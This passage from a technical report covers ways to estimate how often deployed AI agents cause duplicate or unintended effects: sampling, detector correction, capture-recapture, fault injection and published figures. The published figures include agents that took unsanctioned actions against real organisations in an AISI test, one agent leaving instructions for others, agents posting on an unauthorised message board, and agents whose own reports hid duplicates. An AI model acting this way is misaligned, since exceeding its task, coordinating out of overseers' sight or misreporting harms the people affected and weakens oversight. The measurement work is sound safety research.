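The fourth row combines two faults that need different remedies. The provider's timestamp shows whether the action executed before the agent received the timeout (a lost acknowledgement) or after it (a late commit), but only if the provider's and agent's clocks agree.

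An agent's log can show no failures even when the agent's decisions are wrong. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system whose customer-profile service began to time out and fell back on stored or default values. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the system logs showed no failures. The team found the cause by comparing delays in the profile service with later decisions. Pandey is an independent author and gives no data for the case, but the mechanism is ordinary.

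How well matching works depends on what the company records beforehand. Bouke proposes one row per attempt, with the run, the model, the attempt number, whether the attempt took effect, whether a monitor stopped it, and a pointer to the original log. For duplicates, the row should also hold the intended operation, the idempotency key and the provider's ID for the effect.

Reconciliation works only if the other party keeps a complete list of operations and the company can recognise when two entries are the same operation. It fails on a platform that provides no list, and it is less reliable when an agent rewords an email before sending it again.

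### Estimating from a sample

Where matching fails, someone has to read the cases, and duplicates are too rare for reading a random sample to work well. Suppose a company's agents made 1,000,000 writes. A detector, perhaps a rule that looks for similar messages to the same person, flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flagged writes and find 60 real duplicates. They also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged writes and find one duplicate.

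Statisticians call the two groups strata. The estimate multiplies the size of each stratum by the share of duplicates found in it:

2,000 × 60/200 + 998,000 × 1/3,000 = 600 + 333 = 933.

The rate is therefore about 0.093% per write. The reviewers found only one duplicate among the unflagged writes, but leaving those writes out would have cut the estimated total by a third.

The estimate of 333 duplicates is based on only one duplicate found in the sample. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 333 ± 652, which includes negative counts, so an exact binomial interval is better. Its lower end is the rate at which a sample of 3,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least one duplicate, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing at most one. For the unflagged writes, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 1,850 duplicates.

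The interval for the flagged writes is much narrower, about 475 to 740. Computing a 97.5% interval for each stratum, then adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits, gives a cautious combined range of roughly 460 to 2,900 duplicates.

Reviewers should therefore spend more of their time on the unflagged writes. Reading all the remaining flags would remove the uncertainty in the first part of the sum but not the second. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged writes and found ten duplicates, the estimate for this group would still be 333, but its interval would shrink to about 160 to 610.

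Without a detector, 3,200 writes drawn at random from the whole million would contain about three duplicates. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that, in general, random sampling gives an unbiased but highly variable estimate when defects are rare. The ideal sample would concentrate on the defects, but drawing it requires already knowing where they are.

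Software can find suspicious actions much more efficiently than random sampling. *Hodoscope* (2026) ranks agents' actions by how unusual they are compared with other groups' actions. In a test where misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions, the first confirmed case ranked fourth, while random sampling took 91 actions to find one. This is a good way to learn what an agent's duplicates look like before writing a detector. It doesn't give a rate, because the ranking favours unusual actions and so the top of it isn't a representative sample.

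The two-stratum estimate assumes that the company fixed the detector's rule before drawing the sample, that reviewers read a random selection within each stratum, and that the list being sampled includes every event. A list taken from the agent's trace leaves out anything a client library resent, and a larger sample won't reveal those duplicates. The provider's list of effects is safer where one exists.

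### When reviewers disagree

The estimate is very sensitive to reviewers' mistakes among the unflagged writes. Wrongly marking one legitimate write as a duplicate adds 333 events to the estimated total.

Plain agreement between two reviewers gives little reassurance when events are rare. Suppose each marks 10 of the 3,000 writes as duplicates, and they have two writes in common. They agree on 2,984 writes, or 99.5%, almost entirely because most writes are obviously fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

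κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers who each marked 10 writes at random would agree 99.3% of the time, so the actual reviewers' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.2. The company should report kappa or the number of duplicates that both reviewers found. It should also use the provider's records to decide whether each positive in the unflagged stratum is a real duplicate.

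Language models can do some of this reading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used one model to judge each session and mark "tough calls", where repeated judgements might differ. A second model then argued against every case the first had marked as severe. This removes false alarms, but it could only lower the count because the second model rechecked only positives. Finding what the first model missed would require checking a random sample of the negatives.

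### When the sample contains no duplicates

If the reviewers had found no unintended actions in the 3,000 unflagged writes, the estimate for that stratum would be zero, but a true rate of one in 5,000 could easily produce the same result.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for complications they hadn't yet seen. If a complication hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They credit the formula to Hanley.

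The rule follows from asking how high the rate p could be before a clean sample became surprising. The chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. For 3,000 clean writes, the limit is 0.1%, or 998 duplicates among the 998,000 unflagged writes. (This limit leaves 5% on one side. The interval from 8 to 1,850 leaves 2.5% on each side, and the matching upper limit after a clean sample would be about 1,230.)

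A sample with no unintended actions has to be very large to show that such actions are very rare. For example, to support a claim of fewer than one duplicate per 100,000 writes, reviewers have to check 300,000 writes and find no duplicates.

The limit is also not an estimate, and using it as one can overstate the overall rate. Suppose an agent uses ten tools equally often, and reviewers find no unintended actions in 300 writes from each. Applying the rule to each tool gives a limit of 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. Applying the rule once to all 3,000 writes gives a limit of 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this build-up of pessimism.

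*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using everything already known about the rate. For example, a company might have evidence from similar tools that the rate is around one in 1,000, and decide to give that evidence the weight of 1,000 reviewed writes. Adding 3,000 clean writes brings the estimate to one event in 4,000, or 0.025%. This estimate is more useful for a decision than a worst case, but it is only as good as the comparison between the tools. A rate from a refund tool that honours keys is weak evidence about an email tool that doesn't.

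### When duplicates come in clusters

Both the exact interval and the rule of three treat reviewed writes as independent, but one confusing task or a few hours of problems at one provider can produce dozens of duplicates.

Li handled the resemblance between LIMBO's episodes by replacing the number of observations n with a smaller effective number:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here m is the average number of observations per group, and ρ measures how similar observations in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 3,000 writes came from 300 tasks with ten writes each and ρ were 0.1, they would give as much information as 1,579 independent writes. The rule of three would then give a limit of 0.19% instead of 0.1%. Reviewing one write from each of 3,000 tasks avoids most of this loss of information.

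Another method is to redraw the sample many times, each time picking whole tasks or whole customers at random, and see how much the rate varies. Bouke recommends this for runs that share a task. The method needs a fair number of groups. Li had only twelve task templates and rejected it because, with so few groups, the intervals come out too narrow, and a set of episodes without any duplicates appears to have no uncertainty.

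Neither method shows where the duplicates come from. If 40 of the 60 confirmed flags came from one customer's broken integration, the company should report the rate with and without that customer, because fixing the integration would remove most of the flagged duplicates.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Once a company has a detector, it would like to estimate the rate from the number of flags instead of reading cases every month. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

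Let p be the true share of writes that are duplicates and q the share that the detector flags. Sensitivity is the share of duplicates it flags, and specificity is the share of other writes it correctly leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of real duplicates and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, derived in this way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

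p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Take the detector that flags 0.2% of writes, and suppose that tests put its sensitivity at 0.75. If its specificity is 0.999, then

p = (0.002 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.749 = 0.13%.

If its specificity is 0.998, the numerator and the estimate are both zero. One more false alarm per thousand writes therefore lowers the estimate from about 1,300 duplicates in a million writes to none. At 0.997, the formula gives a negative rate.

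Few companies will know the specificity that precisely. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 3,000 ordinary writes without finding a false alarm to show that it is probably at least 0.999. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires real duplicates. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that miss rate is roughly 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Such a test set can overstate sensitivity if people and the detector notice the same obvious cases.

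Recent work applies the estimator to language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases whose true labels are known, then builds a confidence interval around the corrected figure. The statistical result in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires the calibration set to be independent of the data under study.

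The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the detector separates duplicates from other writes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls it J and shows that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J². At J = 0, the detector flags duplicates and other writes equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When events are rare, the estimate is unreliable even at a respectable J of 0.75 if the specificity value used is slightly off.

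The correction assumes that the detector performs on the company's writes as it did on the calibration set. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* makes the same demand of medical tests, that the accuracy figures be unbiased for the application at hand. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, carries over even less well, because it depends on how common the event is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

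precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

In Trofimov and Novikov's AppWorld sample, where about a quarter of the continuations were harmful, Rule B's alerts had a precision of 0.91. If harm followed only 0.1% of the cases the rule checked, its precision would be about 0.03 at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Using two detectors

A company can also estimate how many unintended actions its detectors miss by comparing what two of them find. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

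Suppose a search of the traces finds 60 confirmed duplicates and customer complaints reveal 40, with 20 on both lists. The search found half of the duplicates that customers complained about. If it also found half of all the others, the total is

N = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120.

The two lists together contain 80 different duplicates, so about 40 are on neither.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and contain no false alarms, and that the company can tell when the same event appears on both. Its most doubtful assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 duplicates, 100 obvious and 100 obscure, and each detector finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list will have about 90 entries, with about 65 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 125. This is too low because both detectors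 miss most of the obscure duplicates.

The estimate can also be too high. For example, a search for repeated calls finds the model's own retries, while a search of the provider's records for refunds without a matching call finds resends by a library. The two lists would hardly overlap, so the formula would give a huge total.

OpenAI said that the monitor for its own coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported, as well as others, according to IT Brief Australia. With a complete overlap, the capture–recapture formula estimates that the monitor missed nothing. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that employees report conspicuous cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to flag. A capture–recapture estimate for agents is therefore usually safer as a rough minimum, and only when the detectors look for the same kinds of duplicate.

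### Combining production faults with benchmark results

A company that can't find its duplicates may still be able to count its faults. The expected rate is then a sum over the kinds of fault:

rate = Σ P(fault) × P(duplicate | fault).

The first factor comes from the company's records and the second from a benchmark. Suppose 0.1% of writes lose their acknowledgement and 0.01% commit late. Both figures are invented. With the rates Li measured for frontier models in LIMBO, the sum is

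0.1% × 0.5% + 0.01% × 56% = 5 + 56 = 61 duplicates per million writes.

Over 90% of these unintended actions come from a fault that is a tenth as common as lost acknowledgements, so a company that improved how its agents handle lost acknowledgements would hardly change the total.

With a weaker model the priorities reverse, because lost acknowledgements cause most of the duplicates. The two weaker models in LIMBO produced duplicates in 18% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement and in about 70% with a late commit. At the same fault rates, they would cause about 250 duplicates per million writes, 180 of them from lost acknowledgements. Redelivery at a rate of 0.01% would add about 74 for any model, which is more than the frontier models' total without redelivery.

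Uncertainty in each factor carries through to the result, and a low benchmark rate can still have a high upper limit. GPT-6 Astra caused no duplicates in LIMBO after lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors or half-finished batches, but Li's interval for the rate extends to 9%. If faults affect 0.1% of writes, a true rate of 9% would mean 90 duplicates per million writes.

The fault rates are not easy to measure either, because the company has to look up each timeout in the provider's record to learn which fault caused it. Faults also come in bursts. Li injected one fault per episode, but an agent working through an outage might lose three acknowledgements in a row and issue four refunds. The formula gives the share of writes that end in at least one duplicate, so it would understate the number of extra refunds.

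The benchmark's probabilities also have to fit the company's tools. The 56% depends on a 90-second delay and on how many of LIMBO's writes accept a key. If a provider's slow requests finish within five seconds, an agent that checks after ten seconds will usually see that they finished.

This sum omits some duplicates, including those from steps that run again after an approval, from parallel agents, and from bugs in the agent's own code. If a company estimated 933 duplicates per million writes from its sample and 61 from its fault records, these missing sources would be the first thing to look for, although sampling error or badly measured fault rates could also explain part of the gap.

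### Causing the faults in a staging copy

A company can measure its own probabilities, rather than use the benchmark's, by running its agents in staging, a copy of the production system that touches no real customers. The copy needs the same model, prompts, harness and retry settings as production, and test versions of the outside services. A program between the agent and each service drops a response, delays a request or delivers it twice, and a ledger records every effect.

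Testers should also run each task without a fault for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to faults by dividing the success rate with faults by the success rate without them. For duplicates, it is better to subtract the fault-free rate from the rate with faults, because agents may cause some duplicates even without faults, and division is impossible when the fault-free rate is zero.

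As in LIMBO, the same fault should strike the same chosen write in every run, with identical error text whether or not the write took effect. Li took two further precautions worth copying:

- Runs in which the agent never attempts the chosen write don't count towards the duplicate rate, and the study reports their share separately.
- Simple scripts test the injector before any model does. A script that always resends should cause a duplicate whenever the first write took effect, and one that always reuses its key should never cause any.

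A modest number of runs is enough because the faults are no longer rare. If none of 300 lost acknowledgements leads to a duplicate action, the rule of three puts the rate of duplicates after a lost acknowledgement below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the runs aren't all variants of the same few tasks.

Staging results are wrong when the staging copy differs from production in ways that affect recovery. Test versions of services often hold little data and may show new records immediately. An agent that checks before resending would then look safer than it is, since such agents duplicated far more often in LIMBO when new records were slow to appear. Staging also tests only the faults that someone thought to include, and it doesn't show how often they occur in production.

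### When the model changes during the measurement

All of these methods take time, and agents change quickly. Pandey notes that the behaviour of production systems shifts as companies update models and rewrite prompts, so a single measurement goes out of date.

Suppose the company replaced its model halfway through the month covered by the two-stratum sample. The old model caused 750 duplicates in 500,000 writes, a rate of 0.15%, and the new one caused 183 in another 500,000, a rate of 0.037%. The combined rate for the month, 0.093%, describes neither model. A forecast of 933 duplicates for the next month would be about two and a half times the number expected from the new model.

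If the company records the model, prompt and harness version with every write, it can treat each version as its own stratum, but each version then gets fewer reviewed cases. One duplicate among 3,000 unflagged writes is too few to estimate separate rates for two models, so a company that expects a change should plan a larger sample.

The detector also needs to be recalibrated for the new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that using one calibration for several models can bias the comparison between them. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.13%, but the new model rewords its repeated emails, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.75 to 0.5. With the old calibration, the corrected rate drops to 0.09%, and the company would wrongly conclude that the true rate had fallen by about a third.

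Comparing versions by their ordinary traffic can also mislead, because people may give the new model harder work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns against comparing its figures across models because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. A company can remove this problem by assigning incoming tasks to the two models at random, if it is willing to keep both running for a while.

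Replaying old work is another option. *agent-risk* (2026) analyses tests of changes to agents, which restore logged episodes and observe what happens when the run continues. The harm rate after a restored state may differ from the live rate, so the method sets a limit on that difference for each stratum. If the limit is wide enough, even a low harm rate in the restored runs would be compatible with harm in every live run. The test design takes no samples from such strata, because no number of replays there could show that the changed agent is safe.

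## What published figures on deployed agents show

For a company comparing its agents' rate of duplicate effects with other companies', the closest figures published in 2025 and 2026 come from studies of agents in real use and from a registry of incidents. None of these sources counts duplicate effects separately from other unintended actions.

### Customers' tool calls and programmers' sessions

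Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of single tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers whole sessions between programmers and coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. More than a quarter of those sessions come from the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which also includes ratings of how successful the sessions were.

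| Source | Population and period | Unit | Judge | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls, late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool call | Claude | 0.8% appear irreversible |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions, September 2024 to April 2026 | Problem that the programmer objected to | GPT-5.4 | 16,118 problems, 11 of them with damage that is hard to reverse |
| Baumann and colleagues | About 6,000 sessions, January to April 2026 | Session | A language model | 87.5% rated 50 or higher for success |

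Anthropic's post mentions no check by outsiders. The company compared Claude's judgements with internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the customers' calls. Tang and colleagues had people check samples of GPT-5.4's work and released the labels so that others can repeat the analysis.

Anthropic's 0.8% is the share of tool calls that are irreversible, not the share that are mistakes. An email to a customer, for example, is irreversible but usually what the user wanted. At that rate, a million tool calls would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. If one in 100 of those were an unintended repeat, there would be 80 repeats, and if one in 10,000 were, there would be fewer than one. The 0.8% is compatible with both. It may also leave out some duplicates, since a judge could reasonably call a $40 refund reversible.

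The published figures cover risk, autonomy, safeguards and reversibility, but not repeated calls. Claude judged each call together with the conversation that led up to it, so it could in principle have detected that an agent had sent the same email a minute earlier. Even a count of repeated calls would not show how many of the first attempts had taken effect. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it can't say what share of jobs contained an irreversible action. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, which Anthropic can't distinguish from real use.

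Anthropic also found that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. It treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had nobody watching who could notice a repeat.

Tang and colleagues come closer to counting errors. They looked for places where a programmer corrected the agent or complained, and had GPT-5.4 describe each problem. A second pass discarded nearly half of the descriptions because the conversation didn't support them. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining descriptions and judged 93% to be genuine.

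Of the problems, 90.5% only wasted the programmer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 1,372 damaged something. Based on the published percentages, about 49 of these affected systems outside the programmer's project, or roughly one per 420 sessions. This is the closest figure here to a rate of harmful side effects in real use.

Tang and colleagues' data don't give a duplicate rate, because their seven categories of problem include ignored instructions, faulty code and actions beyond the request, but not repetition. If an agent posted a comment twice and the programmer complained, the case could fit at least three of the categories. If the programmer didn't notice the second comment, or deleted it without complaining, the case would not be in the data. The data also come from programmers who chose to make their sessions public, and from coding agents, which rarely take actions such as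 issuing refunds.

The count of 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage needs particular caution. In a check of 100 problems, GPT-5.4's severity label matched the experts' in only 64. A random sample of that size would most likely contain no such cases, so the check couldn't show how well GPT-5.4 recognises them. If GPT-5.4 wrongly gave this label to one in 1,000 of the other problems, it would produce 16 false cases.

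The success rating isn't much help in finding repeated work either. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings and mostly found that the user had interrupted the agent early or the agent had done unrelated work. A session in which the agent did the job and then repeated part of it might well get a high rating.

A company could add a category for repetition to studies like these, but would have to define the category carefully. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a "Duplicate Step" category for highly similar tool calls made when nothing of substance has changed, such as opening the same part of a file again. A second refund does change something, so a monitor built on this category would miss that expensive repeat while counting harmless ones.

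Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents used by its staff took initiative that the user didn't intend, such as deleting branches of code after misreading an instruction. It has published examples from the log, but didn't give a rate alongside them. Unlike readers of a public issue tracker, Anthropic could calculate a rate because it knows how many sessions its staff ran.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions with one in which users approve them by hand. The company used production sessions, a study with 1,053 paid testers, and attacks by its own staff and outside teams. Anthropic says the classifier mode did at least as well on every measure, but this result doesn't show how common unintended actions are in either mode.

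### The Agent Incident Registry

Unlike Anthropic's log, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on many companies. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, from which they merged 115 duplicates.

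Their counting rules matter for anyone who hopes to read a rate from the total:

- Several reports of one event make one record.
- A campaign makes one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves.
- A security flaw and its later exploitation make two records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of real harm.

The registry would gain one record if an agent emailed 900 customers twice and the company disclosed it, the same as if an agent deleted a single database.

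Kumar and colleagues give each record one of four causal roles and mark harm as "realized" only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

| Causal role | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

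The double refund would belong in the first row, which also includes self-driving vehicles and other physical systems. Excluding those leaves 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved realized harm.

It would be a mistake to conclude that agents cause harm 24% of the time, or even that 24% of their failures do. The 336 are published reports, and nobody knows how many runs they came from. The share mainly reflects who publishes. In the full registry, the records divide by how the event became public:

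| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Suppose agents do the same amount of harm in two consecutive years, and 50 harmful failures become public each year. Researchers also publish 50 demonstrations in the first year and 150 in the second. The share of records that involve harm falls from 50% to 25%, although the agents are no safer.

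The share of records with realized harm depends on which sources are included. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues also note this dependence and say that no count in their paper estimates how often agents fail.

The registry also doesn't establish that more autonomous agents do more harm. Among the 336 records, 8% of those on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involve realized harm. But most of the records on assistants are flaws and demonstrations, while the records on autonomous systems include many real attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% and 45%.

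The published categories don't separate repeated actions from other failures. Repeated actions would most likely fall among the failures without an attacker, and only 38 of those involve a generative system that acted. Few companies would announce that they had issued a $40 refund twice, so even a careful reading of the 38 would reveal little about how common such refunds are.

One curator settled the labels, and a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the curator's decisions. The paper reports no relabelling by an outside group. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

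The registry is better used to find gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all contain an attacker's instruction. A team that ran only such tests would miss failures like the 92 in the registry that needed no attacker. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, permissions and conditions for recovery instead. Li did something similar in LIMBO by dropping and delaying responses.

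### A rate from tests

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Unlike the registry, AISI's *Incident Report* includes the denominator needed to calculate a rate. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

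| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate, 8% of runs, is an average of the models' separate rates of 21%, 3% and zero. It would have been different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or less often.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so AISI doesn't regard them as 19 separate incidents.

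More importantly, customers don't use these models in the way AISI tested them. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. (It planned an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and was still settling the scope.)

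The 8% figure shows that the behaviour is possible and happened more than once, but multiplying it by the number of agents in use won't predict how many of them will do the same. The figure also concerns agents that exceeded their task, whereas an agent that refunds a customer twice usually treats the second refund as part of its task.

Of the 22 well-documented incidents that Bouke reviewed, only one happened in deployment. The others happened in evaluations, internal tests or training. Developers record tests closely and can read every transcript afterwards, so this difference doesn't prove that tests are more dangerous than ordinary use.

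### Why a rate depends on how long an agent may run

A rate per run is hard to interpret without knowing the limit on attempts. By Bouke's formula for the chance of an unwanted event, that limit can matter a lot over long runs.

A hypothetical agent has a 0.1% chance per attempt of doing something unintended and a 1% chance of finishing the job. The last column is for a job that the agent can't finish but keeps attempting indefinitely.

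| Attempts allowed | Runs with an unintended action, ordinary job | Runs with an unintended action, impossible job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 63% |

The chance of a side effect is the same on every attempt, yet the rate per run can be anything from 1% to 63%. On the ordinary job the rate levels off at 9.1%, because most runs finish before anything goes wrong. On the impossible job it keeps climbing towards 100%. If the agent had a 1% chance of giving up on each attempt, the limit on the impossible job would also be 9.1%. An agent that sometimes gives up is therefore much safer on jobs it can't do.

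Bouke also turns the formula round, to find how many attempts a company can allow. As before, e is the chance of an unintended action on each attempt and h the chance that the run ends for any reason. Let ε be the highest acceptable rate per run. The largest safe number of attempts is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

For the ordinary job, e is 0.001 and h is 0.011. A company that accepts an unintended action in 5% of runs can allow 72 attempts per run, or 10 if it accepts only 1%. A company that accepts 10% needs no limit, because the rate never gets that high.

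The calculation assumes that the chances stay the same throughout a run. This only roughly fits duplicate effects, because much of their risk comes right after a timeout or an error. But a longer run usually contains more writes, which create more opportunities for a response to get lost.

Impossible jobs also raise the rate in practice. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Bouke compares the two groups:

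(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47.

An unsolved task was therefore 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. A test set of very hard tasks can produce a far higher rate than a support desk where nearly every refund is possible.

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though they later shortened slightly. If the risk of a side effect per minute is small and constant, the risk in such a stretch nearly doubled. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so the average across all stretches would hardly have changed.

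Published evaluations often omit the information needed to adjust for the attempt limit. Of the 102 that Bouke audited, 79 don't distinguish runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed for another reason, and 90 don't state whether the agent knew its limit. An agent that knows it has one attempt left may behave differently from one that doesn't, so a rate measured with a limit of 10 attempts may not apply to a limit of 100, even after adjustment with the formula.

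### Who has the data for a duplicate rate

Li's LIMBO isolates duplicate effects, but it uses simulated services and faults that Li introduced. Calculating the same figure for real use would require knowing how many times each effect should have happened, how many times it did, and the total number of operations. Agents' own reports can't replace these counts, because in Li's tests they usually gave no indication of a duplicate.

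The data exist, but different organisations hold them.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the agent | The user's request, the agent's log, and its own account with the service | Duplicates on services that provide no list |
| The model's developer | The tool calls and responses in many customers' conversations | Whether a write that timed out took effect, or whether a library resent it |
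| The payment or email service | Every refund or message it executed, for many companies | What the user asked for, and whether an agent sent the request |
| The customer | The second refund or email | How many other customers got one |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe this split for a different purpose, tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it. The harmed service sees what the agent did, and the model's developer holds logs that identify the account, but neither can connect the two alone. They propose placing distinctive text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The developer then searches its logs for that code within a short period.

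Refunds already come with a code of this kind. If a payment service gave a developer the codes for all refunds that agents had requested in one week, the developer could count how many never reached a model. Each missing code would point to a lost response or to a refund that the agent didn't know about. Chocron and colleagues don't suggest this use, and it would require the companies' permission and a reliable way to mark requests from agents. It would also identify only possible duplicate refunds, because a refund with a missing code may still be the only one the customer received.

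The company that runs the agent needs no such arrangement, since it can compare its own log with its own account at the service. It could publish the result without naming customers. To interpret the number of duplicate refunds, readers would also need the number of refunds that customers were due, the period covered, the model and its retry settings, and how the company searched for duplicates.
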